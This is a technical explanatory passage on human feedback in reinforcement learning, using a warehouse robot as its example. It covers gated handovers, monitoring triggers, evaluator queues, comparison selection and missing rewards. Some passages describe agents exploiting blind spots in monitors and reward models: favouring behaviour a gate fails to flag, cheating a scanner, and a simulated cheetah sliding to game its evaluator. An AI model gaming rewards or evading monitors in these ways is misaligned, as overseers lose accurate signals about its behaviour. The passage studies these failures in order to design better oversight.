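In some systems, a person takes over when the agent gets into trouble. A separate program, called a gate, can decide when to hand over control, so nobody has to watch all the time. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, use one simulated drive to show how two common gates fail. A gate based on the agent's uncertainty did not request help while the car pointed the wrong way, because an agent can stop being uncertain about a dangerous place after a few visits. A gate trained to imitate people's past interventions requested help when the car was safe, probably because people are overcautious near danger.

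Their alternative, AGSA, trains the gate on people's opinions of its requests:

1. The gate hands over control when it estimates that doing so will lead to better results than leaving the agent in charge.
2. The person marks whether the request was justified.
3. The person drives for a set number of steps.
4. The person says whether this intervention went better than the previous one.

A reward model learns from the comparisons, and the gate learns from that model and from the marks. The driving agent gets a reward of −1 for the action just before each handover and 0 for everything else, so it learns to avoid situations in which the gate requests help. It doesn't copy the person, who may drive badly.

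To isolate the gate's effect, Xue and colleagues replaced the gate and left the agent's training unchanged. They used three simulated walking and running tasks, with trained policies in place of people. The table gives average scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Task | AGSA's gate | Uncertainty gate | Imitation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 94 | 81 | 90 |
| Walker2d | 118 | 18 | 6 |
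| HalfCheetah | 87 | 22 | 77 |

The choice of trigger hardly mattered on the easy Hopper task but was decisive on Walker2d. SPARQ's cube task may also have been too easy to show a difference.

Students with little or no experience of a driving simulator supervised a car in it for 20,000 steps, with random delays in the controls. AGSA required their supervision on 7,900 steps, and the trained car completed 40% of its test drives. The best competing method reached 19% with people watching all 20,000 steps. The uncertainty gate required supervision on 17,300 steps and the imitation gate on 9,400, but the cars trained with them completed no test drives. These figures are averages over three training runs. AGSA's car also had more safety violations per test drive than the best competitor's (5.8 against 3.9), though a car that gets further has more opportunities for them.

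Even AGSA called for a person on about 40% of steps, far more than the warehouse company's 6% of fetches. People mark only the requests that its gate makes, so the gate gets no feedback on the moments when it should have asked and didn't. The agent also loses reward whenever the gate calls for help, so training favours any behaviour that the gate fails to recognise as dangerous.

### What each signal misses

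All the triggers so far monitor progress, uncertainty or risk. In the warehouse, each would catch some faults and miss others.

| Signal | Triggers a request when | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | The score falls or stops improving | The robot starts dropping boxes before the scanner | Crushed goods in boxes that scan normally |
| Uncertainty | Models disagree or the situation is unfamiliar | An unusual type of box | A familiar mistake that the models agree is correct |
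| Risk | A predictor expects harm | A person stepping into the aisle | A kind of harm that the predictor has never seen |

These triggers also differ in their false alarms. A progress trigger fires even when a robot has nothing left to learn. An uncertainty trigger fires on harmless novelty, such as a new colour of packing tape. A risk trigger can fire on every fetch near glassware, however well the robot performs.

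The triggers also differ in timing. Progress falls only after the robot has begun to fail, so a progress trigger suits slow problems that the company can correct later. A risk trigger can act before the damage, which matters when a person is in the aisle. Uncertainty is often the most useful of the three for requesting labels, since it identifies cases the reward model can learn from.

Combining the triggers covers more faults, but their false alarms add up. With three triggers, each with a 1.8% bound per window, the company should allow for up to 11 false alarms over the run instead of the 3.7 for one trigger. Watching for sudden rises in the scanner's success rate as well as drops would double the bound for that trigger. A sudden rise might mean that the robot has found a way to cheat the scanner or that it has learned to grip boxes properly.

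No combination of these signals covers everything, and a log of scanner results can look the same whether or not some accepted deliveries are hacks. The company should therefore also pick some fetches at random, regardless of the signals. Suppose it reserves 200 judgements for these fetches, and evaluators catch 80% of crushed goods. If the robot crushes 1% of its boxes, the chance that evaluators catch at least one case is 80%. That chance is close to 100% if the robot crushes 5% of its boxes, but only 27% if it crushes 0.2%. A random sample this small will find common faults that the triggers miss, but it can easily overlook rare ones.

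The random sample also shows how well the triggers work. If evaluators find crushed goods in windows that raised no alarm, the company learns that its signals miss some failures. The triggered judgements can't reveal these misses, and they are a poor guide to how often the robot fails, since the company chose those fetches because something looked wrong. Random judgements can also be used, for example, to test whether an automatic judge has drifted.

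### When many agents share few evaluators

A request sent as soon as a signal crosses its threshold may still wait a long time for an answer. In a simple queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time to answer each one follows an exponential distribution, and one evaluator takes them in order. If the evaluator can handle *μ* requests an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from request to answer is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours. For an evaluator who can handle 20 requests an hour, the average is 6 minutes when 10 arrive per hour and 60 minutes when 19 arrive.

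If a robot makes 50 fetches an hour, a budget of 600 judgements over 10,000 fetches comes to three requests an hour. One evaluator could serve three robots with an average delay of about 5 minutes, or six with an average delay of 30 minutes. With seven, requests would arrive faster than the evaluator could answer them, so the queue would keep growing.

Triggers make the problem worse because their requests tend to come in bursts. If 30 robots run the same policy and all meet a new kind of box on the same morning, the evaluator needs an hour and a half to answer one request from each. Sharing a queue between evaluators reduces the delays caused by ordinary variation. If two evaluators have separate queues of 19 requests an hour each, a request waits 60 minutes on average for its answer to come back. If they share one queue of 38 requests an hour, the average falls to 31 minutes.

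*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) examines which agents should ask questions when several share one person. Each agent in the model has a task that needs a missing piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Searches, interruptions, answers and delays all have costs, and a central controller tries to minimise the total.

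Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each agent separately can always identify the best question to answer next. In their example, task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and its search has a 10% chance. When these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. When there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A robot that ranks its own requests by uncertainty can't account for this.

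An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits, whereas a search would take time away from that work. Letting agents withdraw questions also encourages them to ask early. In one worked case, allowing withdrawal raised the chance that the person had to answer, from 50% to 75%, but lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

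The exact solution becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair, then calculate how much the total penalty rises when two tasks share a person instead of having one each. Suppose two tasks can only wait for an answer, with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the total penalty. The controller sums these increases over all pairs to estimate how each decision would affect the other agents.

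In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost with this method was 0.07% higher than with the best possible policy. It was 18% to 31% lower than with three simple rules, including one that always asks about the most important unresolved task. Much of that reduction came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task. The cost was only 1.1% lower than with a policy that also did this but ignored the other agents, though the difference grew to 12% in simulations with 48 tasks.

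Wang and colleagues also tested the method on language-model agents that chose suppliers, using a program in place of the person. When the person was seldom available and searches were expensive, the method cost 11% less than the policy that ignored other agents. There were only ten groups of tasks and the result varied widely, but the researchers' model predicted a similar saving. When the person was always available, coordination made little or no difference.

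The model assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never proceeds on a guess. It also treats the person's availability as independent from one period to the next, while real evaluators tend to work in sessions. The questions in it are about missing facts in a task, not the quality of an agent's behaviour during training, so the percentages don't apply to the warehouse, but the case for a central queue still does. The company could send all its robots' requests through one queue, merge those about the same new type of box, and withdraw any about a grip that the robot has stopped using.

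## Which behaviour to show the evaluator

Once a session starts, the company has to choose which clips its evaluators will see. If it has recorded 1,000 fetches, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a session of 60 comparisons covers about one in 8,000 of them. State-dependent sampling chooses pairs based on what the robot is doing in each clip.

### Five ways to choose

Random choice gives every pair the same chance of being shown. It needs no extra computation and gives a representative sample of the recordings, but it wastes judgements on pairs with an obvious answer, such as one where the robot places a box gently in one recording and drops it in the other.

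Choosing by disagreement is the most common alternative. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train three reward models on the same labels, each from different random starting values.
2. Draw a large batch of random pairs from the stored behaviour.
3. Let each model predict the chance that the evaluator will prefer the first clip.
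4. Show the evaluator the pairs whose three predictions have the highest variance.

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use a standard formula for it. Let H(p) be the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer that has probability *p*, so that H is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. Then

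information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the company knew the right reward model. The table applies both measures to four pairs from the warehouse, treating three models as equally plausible.

| Pair | Predictions of the three models | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different ways of throwing a box | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
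| Slow placement, quick placement | 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| Gentle placement, dropped box | 95%, 90%, 85% | 0.002 | 0.01 bits |
| Two nearly identical placements | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 bits |

In the last row, the models all assign each answer a 50% probability, so the evaluator's answer would not help distinguish between them. If evaluators are wrong 15% of the time, the information gain for the top pair falls from 0.35 to 0.16 bits.

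A diversity rule keeps a session from filling with near-copies, such as 60 pairs that all show the same odd throw. It groups similar candidates into clusters and takes one from each.

Under the remaining rule, the company shows only clips that resemble how the robot behaves under its current policy. The simplest way to do this is to choose from the robot's latest episodes.

### A clip the robot will never produce again

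Suppose the robot threw some boxes onto the station during its first few hundred fetches. By fetch 5,000 it places every box, though at varying speeds. The old recordings are still in storage, but no evaluator has compared two throws.

Disagreement and information gain are both about four times higher for the pair of throws than for the pair of placements, so either measure would select the throws. The evaluator's answer will make the reward models agree about throwing, but the robot has stopped throwing, so the label doesn't change the reward on any of its current fetches. The choice between slow and quick placement comes up in all 5,000 remaining fetches, and the models still disagree about it as much as before. Multiplying each pair's variance by the share of current fetches that resemble it would rank the placements first, because the throws would score zero.

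The label on the throws could still matter if the reward model came to overrate throwing. The robot would then start throwing again, and a rule based on current behaviour could find the throws among its latest episodes. By then, however, the robot would have broken some of the company's goods.

### Query-policy misalignment

The comparisons that most improve the reward model overall may do little to improve the policy, because they concern behaviour that the current policy rarely shows. Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment. They propose that it explains why elaborate selection rules had often beaten random choice only marginally in earlier experiments.

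In their simplest demonstration, an agent must learn to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one from eight comparisons in all. Choosing clips at random or by disagreement tended to yield clips from places that the current policy did not visit. Choosing recent clips led to much faster learning. On three simulated walking and running tasks, they also measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the selected clips. This likelihood was low when PEBBLE, the standard algorithm, chose clips by disagreement. Switching to recent clips and changing nothing else raised it and considerably improved the agents' performance.

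A short inequality explains why recent behaviour should matter more. Let ε be the reward model's average error over what the current policy does, γ the discount factor, and α the average error in the agent's estimate of long-run value under the learned reward. Then

average error in the policy's true long-run value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ at 0.99, the inequality multiplies the reward model's error by 100, but it leaves out errors about behaviour the agent has abandoned. It covers only how accurately the agent can value its current policy. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it seldom takes, and the inequality gives no guarantee about those.

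The remedy, QPA, picks pairs of clips at random from the latest episodes, usually the last ten, and needs only one reward model. The agent takes half of its training experience from those same episodes and half from everything stored. QPA also cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips to give the reward model more examples.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a version of PEBBLE in which the reward model labels extra pairs itself when it is confident. PEBBLE and SURF both chose pairs by disagreement. A program compared the pairs using the true reward. The table gives final scores averaged over five runs, and the score for the drawer task is the percentage of successes.

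| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

QPA had a higher average than PEBBLE and SURF on all nine tasks in the study, but the size of its advantage is less certain because results varied widely between runs. In two-legged walking, QPA led PEBBLE by roughly four standard errors but SURF by only about two. The three robot-arm tasks add little evidence, because QPA beat PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points with standard deviations mostly around 40 points.

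The selection rule accounts for only part of the gain. When Hu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, showing the evaluator recent clips helped, but the full benefit also required training on recent experience. Cutting up the clips usually helped too.

In one test, drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole store of old behaviour made the results worse. But clips drawn from too few episodes begin to look alike, and in another test five episodes were not always better than ten. For the warehouse company, the right window depends on how fast the robot is changing. The last 100 fetches may be recent enough late in training but too many during a week of rapid progress.

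In the only test with real people, two members of the research team gave 100 preferences on the running task, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The test also exposed a flaw in the simulated evaluator, which rewarded only forward speed and so rated a clip of the cheetah lying back and sliding forward above a clip of it standing still. Agents trained on the simulated evaluator's answers sometimes rolled over, while those trained on people's answers ran more naturally.

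This kind of misalignment arises in algorithms that store old behaviour and learn from it repeatedly. An algorithm that trains only on fresh behaviour also picks its comparisons from fresh behaviour, but it needs many more attempts to learn.

### Combining the rules

Pairs drawn from recent behaviour can still be redundant or obvious. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects pairs for uncertainty and diversity as well as closeness to the current policy. It counts only uncertainty that more labels could remove, and uses clustering to filter out similar queries. Their abstract reports that DUO can outperform leading methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with the same number of queries, and that it tolerates teachers who answer irrationally.

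The warehouse company could apply the same three ideas in order. It would take the latest 100 fetches, keep the 300 pairs of fetches on which its reward models disagree most, group these pairs into 60 clusters, and show the evaluator one pair from each.

Language models pose a different problem, because developers usually have the current model write both answers to a prompt, so every comparison is close to the current policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling both answers this way is still not the best choice. A reward model learns from errors in predicted probabilities, but the policy needs accurate differences in reward, and the probability curve flattens as the difference grows. If the true difference is 1 and the model predicts 0, the probability is off by 23 percentage points. If the true difference is 3 and the model predicts 2, it is off by only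 7, so the same error in reward has less than a third of the influence on training.

Their theoretical scheme corrects this by showing more pairs with a large predicted difference. For some prompts, both answers come from the current model as usual. For the rest, one answer comes from a version pushed further in the direction that training has taken, and the other from a version moved back towards the original model. The proportions are such that a pair with a predicted difference *d* appears in proportion to

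(chance that the current model writes both answers) × (2 + exp(*d*) + exp(−*d*))

Relative to ties, pairs with a difference of 2 therefore appear 2.4 times as often as they would under ordinary sampling. This exactly cancels the flattening when the predicted differences are right. When they are nearly right, training on the labels moves the policy in the direction that most increases the true objective, apart from a small second-order error.

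PILAF, a simplified version of the scheme for practical use, gave higher rewards than the alternatives in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while moving the model less far from its starting point. When the researchers collected labels after each full pass of training, it cut labelling and computing by more than 40%. A separate reward model supplied all the labels, and the theory assumes that evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the saving could be smaller with human evaluators.

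### Choosing which rewards to label

Sometimes the agent cannot produce new behaviour, and the company has only a store of past attempts. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, ask which situations in such a store should receive rewards when the budget covers only a few. Checking every selection is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 situations out of 100. In many of their small test problems, adding the most useful situation at each step came close to the best selection. But this method requires knowing how well each resulting policy performs, which a company usually can't measure cheaply.

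The most useful rewards were along the best routes and at points where the agent could recover after straying from them. In the warehouse, these would be the rewards on the normal path to the station and just after a box starts to slip. Random choice worked surprisingly well in some problems, because it could still be valuable to label situations that the recorded policy rarely visited.

This finding only seems to conflict with the advice to judge recent behaviour alone, because that advice is for agents that are still acting. A robot in training will sometimes let boxes slip, so its latest episodes will include recoveries. With a fixed store of data, the company has to search for them.

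Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, keep the labels and train a reward model on them, which then fills in the missing rewards. In the setting that they analyse, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

(a term fixed by the stored data) + c × √(average of σ² over what the best policy does)

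Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a situation and action, and *c* depends on the discount factor, the number of labels and the required confidence. Labels can reduce only the second term, and only by reducing uncertainty in situations the best policy reaches, whereas QPA reduces it in situations the current policy reaches.

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, works with an estimate that improves as labels come in:

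1. Fit a cautious reward model, which marks down rewards that it is unsure of, and train a policy on its predictions.
2. Take the steps in the data that this policy values most as temporary targets.
3. For each unlabelled step, estimate how strongly the behaviour that follows it overlaps with the targets. Blend this with how common the step is in the data, in case the targets are wrong. The result is the step's reachability.
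4. Label the step with the highest score, reachability × σ² / (1 + σ²), and repeat.

Suppose the reward model is very unsure about a disused corner of the warehouse, where σ² is 1 and reachability is 0.01. The corner scores 0.005. The last turn before the station has a lower σ², 0.25, but a higher reachability, 0.1, so it scores 0.02 and gets the label.

In artificial worlds with 48 states that met the theory's assumptions exactly, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return from full labelling, while random choice needed 132. The next table shows the percentage of states that had to be labelled to reach the same level in harder simulated tasks. Information-directed reward learning (IDRL) chooses the labels that should best reveal which of several promising policies is best.

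| Selection rule | Medium maze | Large maze | Cheetah running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

Uncertainty alone was barely better than random choice in the mazes, where most uncertain places lie off any useful route, but in the running task it saved about two-thirds of the labels. The advantage also depended on the target return. To reach only 80% of the full return in the running task, SURE needed 0.30% of the states and random choice needed 0.36%.

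Even these small percentages amount to many labels because the data sets are huge. The large maze has about 4 million recorded steps, so 0.15% is roughly 6,000 labels, ten times the warehouse company's whole budget. Each label was also the exact numerical reward from the data set, which gives more information than a person's preference between two clips.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to language models that solve maths and logic problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the most common answer serves as a provisional label. Training on these labels alone worked at first and then collapsed, because the model kept reinforcing its own mistakes. The researchers measure a true label's value by how much it would change the training signal.

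Suppose five of eight answers are "12" and three are "15". The algorithm scales each answer's reward by the mean and standard deviation of the group, so the provisional label gives each "12" a signal of +0.77 and each "15" a signal of −1.29. If "12" is correct, a true label changes nothing. If "15" is correct, all the signs flip, and the distance between the two sets of signals is 5.7. If both answers are wrong, every signal should be zero, and the distance is 2.8. A true label is therefore most useful when the majority is wrong and a minority has the right answer.

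The company can't calculate this distance before it has the label, so the researchers' method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict it. CARE keeps provisional labels that look reliable, buys true labels where the expected change is largest, and discards the remaining problems. With true labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently did better than training on majority answers. In a preliminary test using the actual distances, choosing problems by distance worked best, while choosing them at random or by the spread of the answers didn't stop training from collapsing. The true labels were known correct answers, so human error didn't affect the results.

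### What theory guarantees

Kong and Yang, in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a limit on how many questions an agent needs. The agent first explores without any reward until it has collected enough experience to plan for whatever task people later specify. It then asks whether particular actions were good or bad. Each question goes to the action on which two reward functions differ most, among those that are still close to each other on the actions already selected. The number of questions for each step of an episode grows at most in proportion to

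(D² + D log(1/δ)) × (log D)² / Δ²

*D* measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. For linear reward functions, it is roughly the number of features. The method fails with probability at most δ. The margin, Δ, is the smallest distance between 50% and the probability that an evaluator calls an action good.

The formula does not include the accuracy required of the final policy, because with enough questions the agent probably learns the right verdict for every action in its data and then only has to plan. The formula also omits the complexity of the environment's dynamics, though this does affect how long the agent must explore.

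The selection doesn't depend on the answers, so the company could send all the questions in a single batch. Collecting every label at the start failed for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, but Kong and Yang's agent explores widely before asking any questions.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The set of candidate functions must include one that describes the evaluators correctly, and their errors must be independent, which rules out mistakes that everybody shares. The margin Δ must also hold for every action, including borderline ones. If evaluators are wrong 15% of the time on every action, Δ is 0.35, but if they are wrong 40% of the time on the hardest cases, Δ falls to 0.1 and the bound grows twelvefold. With ten features and a Δ of 0.35, D²/Δ² is 816 per step of the episode, before including the logarithms and an unstated constant. The theorem therefore shows how the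 number of judgements needed grows, but the company can't use it to work out whether 600 are enough.

### When careful selection does worse than random choice

Park and Collins provide the clearest evidence against relying on information gain. They simulated 30 users of an assistive device such as an exoskeleton, each with different preferences over outcomes such as the effort of walking. In every round, the device tried a new setting and the user compared it with the previous one. With eight outcomes, choosing settings at random took 958 comparisons to predict preferences with 10% error, and choosing them by information gain took 563.

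Information gain lost that 41% saving as the researchers added outcomes, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, large regions have almost no data, so the predictions of plausible reward models differ greatly there. Information gain favours comparisons that would settle these differences, even when settling them doesn't help elsewhere. IDRL's poor result in the running task may have a similar cause, since the return estimates it relies on became less reliable there.

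The paper's rule scores a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty across a whole group of undecided comparisons, not just the one being asked. It needed 413 comparisons with eight outcomes and kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew. It also did well on pairs with a clear winner, where choosing questions by information gain did worse than choosing at random. Most of the comparisons went to distinguishing close pairs. On a test set without the closest pairs, the rule reached 10% error after about 50 comparisons.

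Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. Suppose a reward model puts the difference between two clips at 3, give or take 2, and between two others at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first range lies entirely above zero, so the order of that pair is already clear, but the order of the second pair is unknown. Classical rules would still ask about the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's methods take into account whether the order is already clear, and they needed fewer labels than existing methods on synthetic data and real preference data sets.

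The same pairs are also the hardest for people to judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, evaluators choose the better of two clips only 52.5% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.1. By the information formula for noisy judgements, the number of judgements needed to settle a pair's order, compared with perfect evaluators, is about 400 times as high when the rewards differ by 0.1 and about five times as high when they differ by 1. Zhao and Jun want to put every pair in the right order, so they cannot avoid near-ties. A company that wants a better robot loses little by confusing two placements that are almost equally good. PILAF is designed to produce a better policy, and it favours pairs with large differences.

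A person may also struggle because a clip is unfamiliar or complicated. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes to a piece of work, such as computer code. In their model, a user is less likely to accept a suggestion the further it departs from the current version, because larger changes are harder to evaluate. They prove that the assistant learns most about this difficulty from a suggestion the user will probably reject. In their worked example, the user would accept it about 17% of the time. The result comes from a mathematical model of assistance, but it suggests that questions for finding an evaluator's limits should differ from those for learning the reward.

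Selecting more informative comparisons can bring little benefit if evaluators make more mistakes on them. Suppose a rule finds pairs that would be twice as informative with perfect evaluators, but people get 25% of them wrong, compared with 15% of other pairs. Each judgement then carries 0.25 of the information of a perfect one, instead of 0.49. Twice 0.25 is 0.50, so the company gains almost nothing by using the rule. In Park and Collins's simulations, noise increased the relative advantage of careful selection, but the noise did not depend on how strange or confusing the comparison looked.

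### Testing a selection rule against random choice

The company can check whether its rule helps by setting aside a random sample:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from recent fetches over several sessions, have evaluators compare them, and keep the answers out of training.
2. Choose 250 of the other 500 comparisons with the selection rule and 250 at random from the same recent fetches.
3. Train one reward model on each set of 250 and have both predict the 100 held-out answers.
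4. Look at the pairs on which the two models differ, and count how often each was right.

If the models differ on 20 of the 100 pairs, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.5 percentage points. For the company to be fairly confident that the selection rule helps, the model trained with it would need to agree with the evaluators on about 15 of those 20. That is a 10-point gap in agreement, which corresponds to a true gap of about 14 points if the evaluators are wrong 15% of the time. The test can therefore detect a large advantage but not a small one. It adds little to labelling costs, because the company can train its final reward model on all 600 labels afterwards.

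The held-out pairs must be random, because the pairs that the rule selected are harder than usual and accuracy on them is a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary fetches. They must also be recent, or the test will measure accuracy on behaviour that the robot no longer shows. Park and Collins sort their test pairs by the true difference in reward, so that high accuracy on easy pairs doesn't hide failures on close ones. The company doesn't know the true differences, but it can ask evaluators to mark each preference as clear or slight.

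A reward model that predicts more verdicts still doesn't guarantee a better robot. If the company has a simulator, it can train several robots with each reward model and ask evaluators to judge random fetches from both groups without telling them which is which. Each group needs several robots because single runs vary so much that one lucky run could easily make a useless rule look good. In Hu and colleagues' walking task, the standard deviation between runs was 130 to 170 points.

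## Keeping learning stable between judgements

Even well-chosen judgements leave long gaps between them. The warehouse robot makes 50 fetches an hour, so if a session follows every 900 fetches, it keeps changing its policy for 18 hours before anyone checks the result. Engineers use "instability" for several different failures in such gaps. The robot's estimates of what its actions are worth may settle on wrong values, or never settle, because most actions are never judged. Its policy may drift until it behaves in ways that no evaluator has judged. Or it may learn to exploit the mistakes of a reward model that nobody has updated. Drift makes exploitation more likely, but it can also be harmless, as when the robot finds a better way to place boxes.

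### When silence counts as zero

Recording a reward of zero for every fetch without a verdict can teach a robot to prefer the worse grip. Suppose evaluators score a top grip 1.0 whenever they judge it, but judge only 30% of its fetches because the robot's arm often blocks the camera. They score a side grip 0.6 and judge 80% of its fetches. With the zeros included, the top grip averages 0.30 and the side grip 0.48, so the robot learns to prefer the side grip, and more data reinforces that preference.

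The usual correction divides each verdict by the probability that evaluators would judge that fetch. The top grip then earns 3.33 on 30% of its fetches and nothing on the rest, which averages 1.0. The side grip earns 0.75 on 80% of its fetches, which averages 0.6. The correction removes the bias but adds variance. If an action is always worth *r* and evaluators judge it with probability *p*, the variance of its corrected reward is

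r² × (1 − p) / p

The variance is 2.33 for the top grip and 0.09 for the side grip. The robot would have to try each grip about 60 times for the 0.4 difference between them to reach twice its standard error. At the company's overall rate of 6%, the variance for an action worth 1.0 is 15.7.

Averaging only the judged fetches would be simpler, and for these two grips it would give 1.0 and 0.6 with no extra variance. But the average is biased when the judgement rate varies within one action. Suppose half the boxes the robot lifts with a new grip contain glass and half contain books. The glass fetches are worth 0.2, and evaluators judge 50% of them. The book fetches are worth 1.0, and evaluators judge 10% of them. The grip's true average is 0.6, but the judged fetches average only 0.33 because most of them involve glass. Dividing each verdict by that fetch's own judgement probability corrects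 the average to 0.6.

Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, builds this correction into Q-learning and gives conditions under which the estimates converge to the right values with probability 1:

- Once the situation and action are known, the chance of a verdict does not depend on the reward.
- That chance stays above some fixed minimum for every action in every situation.
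- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation.
- Its learning steps shrink, but not too fast. Their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite, as with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- Whatever the agent can't observe about its situation makes no difference to which action is best.

The proofs in this single-author preprint are brief, and its only simulation hides part of the agent's state, not its rewards. Practical systems most often break the condition on learning steps, because many use a constant step. With a step of 0.1 and a 6% judgement rate, a single verdict on an action worth 1.0 raises its estimated value by about 1.6. Each fetch without a verdict then lowers the estimate by 10%. In the long run, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the robot's preference between two similar grips would keep flipping.

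### When the reward decides whether anyone reports it

The condition that verdicts don't depend on the reward fails whenever people choose what to report. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives the example of patients who are more likely to skip a health questionnaire when their symptoms get worse. The recorded answers are then misleading even if the hospital knows each patient's condition and treatment.

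The warehouse company would have this problem if it relied on customers' reports. Suppose the robot crushes 10% of its boxes, and customers report on 60% of the crushed boxes and 5% of the intact ones. Crushed boxes make up 57% of the reports. If an intact box is worth 1 and a crushed one 0, the reports average 0.43, while the true average is 0.90. Dividing each reported value by the overall report rate of 10.5% and averaging over all boxes gives 0.43 again. The company would need separate rates for crushed and intact boxes, and it can't calculate those without knowing how many unreported boxes were crushed.

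Wei and colleagues get around this by using what happens next. Suppose a camera at the station detects spilled goods after 80% of crushed boxes and 10% of intact ones. The company can learn these two figures from the reported boxes alone, as long as customers respond only to the condition of the box. It then looks for a score *x* for "spill" and a score *y* for "no spill" that average out to the true reward in both cases:

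0.8x + 0.2y = 0 for crushed boxes

0.1x + 0.9y = 1 for intact boxes

The solution is −0.29 for a spill and 1.14 for no spill. The camera detects a spill after 17% of all boxes, so the average score is 0.17 × (−0.29) + 0.83 × 1.14, or 0.90, which is correct. Wei and colleagues call such a set of scores a bridge function. Using one avoids dividing by small probabilities but requires a later observation that carries information about the reward. If goods break without spilling, the camera doesn't help. Their method also only evaluates a given policy from stored records and does not train an agent.

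A company that draws lots to decide which fetches to judge avoids the problem, because it sets the probabilities itself and the condition of the box can't affect them.

Random gaps in feedback need not make learning much less efficient. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that sometimes never receive an observation of their state and reward. Over *K* episodes, their regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that faces the same gaps, grows at most in proportion to the square root of *K*, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The result assumes, among other things, that each observation arrives with at least some fixed probability and that the agent is told when one is missing. An agent that treats a missing reward as zero lacks that information. Monitored Markov decision processes,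 in which an agent can influence whether it sees its reward, also distinguish a hidden reward from a reward of zero.

### Late, missing and discontinued feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested feedback that arrives late, often goes missing and eventually stops. Their method combines two earlier ones. Deep TAMER trains a neural network to predict what feedback a person would give for each action, and takes the action with the best prediction. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, estimates long-run reward from the environment and ignores people. DQN-TAMER trains both networks separately and takes the action with the highest value of

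α_q × (predicted long-run reward) + α_h × (predicted feedback)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step. The feedback network trains only on feedback that someone gave, so missing feedback doesn't count as a zero. It also trains repeatedly on stored past feedback.

In most of the tests, a program simulated the human observer. It approved moves that brought the agent closer to its goal and disapproved of all others. In tests with delayed feedback, 30% of the feedback arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The agent wasn't given these figures and treated the three delays as equally likely. The tasks were a small maze and a taxi world, in which the agent had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each result is an average of 30 runs.

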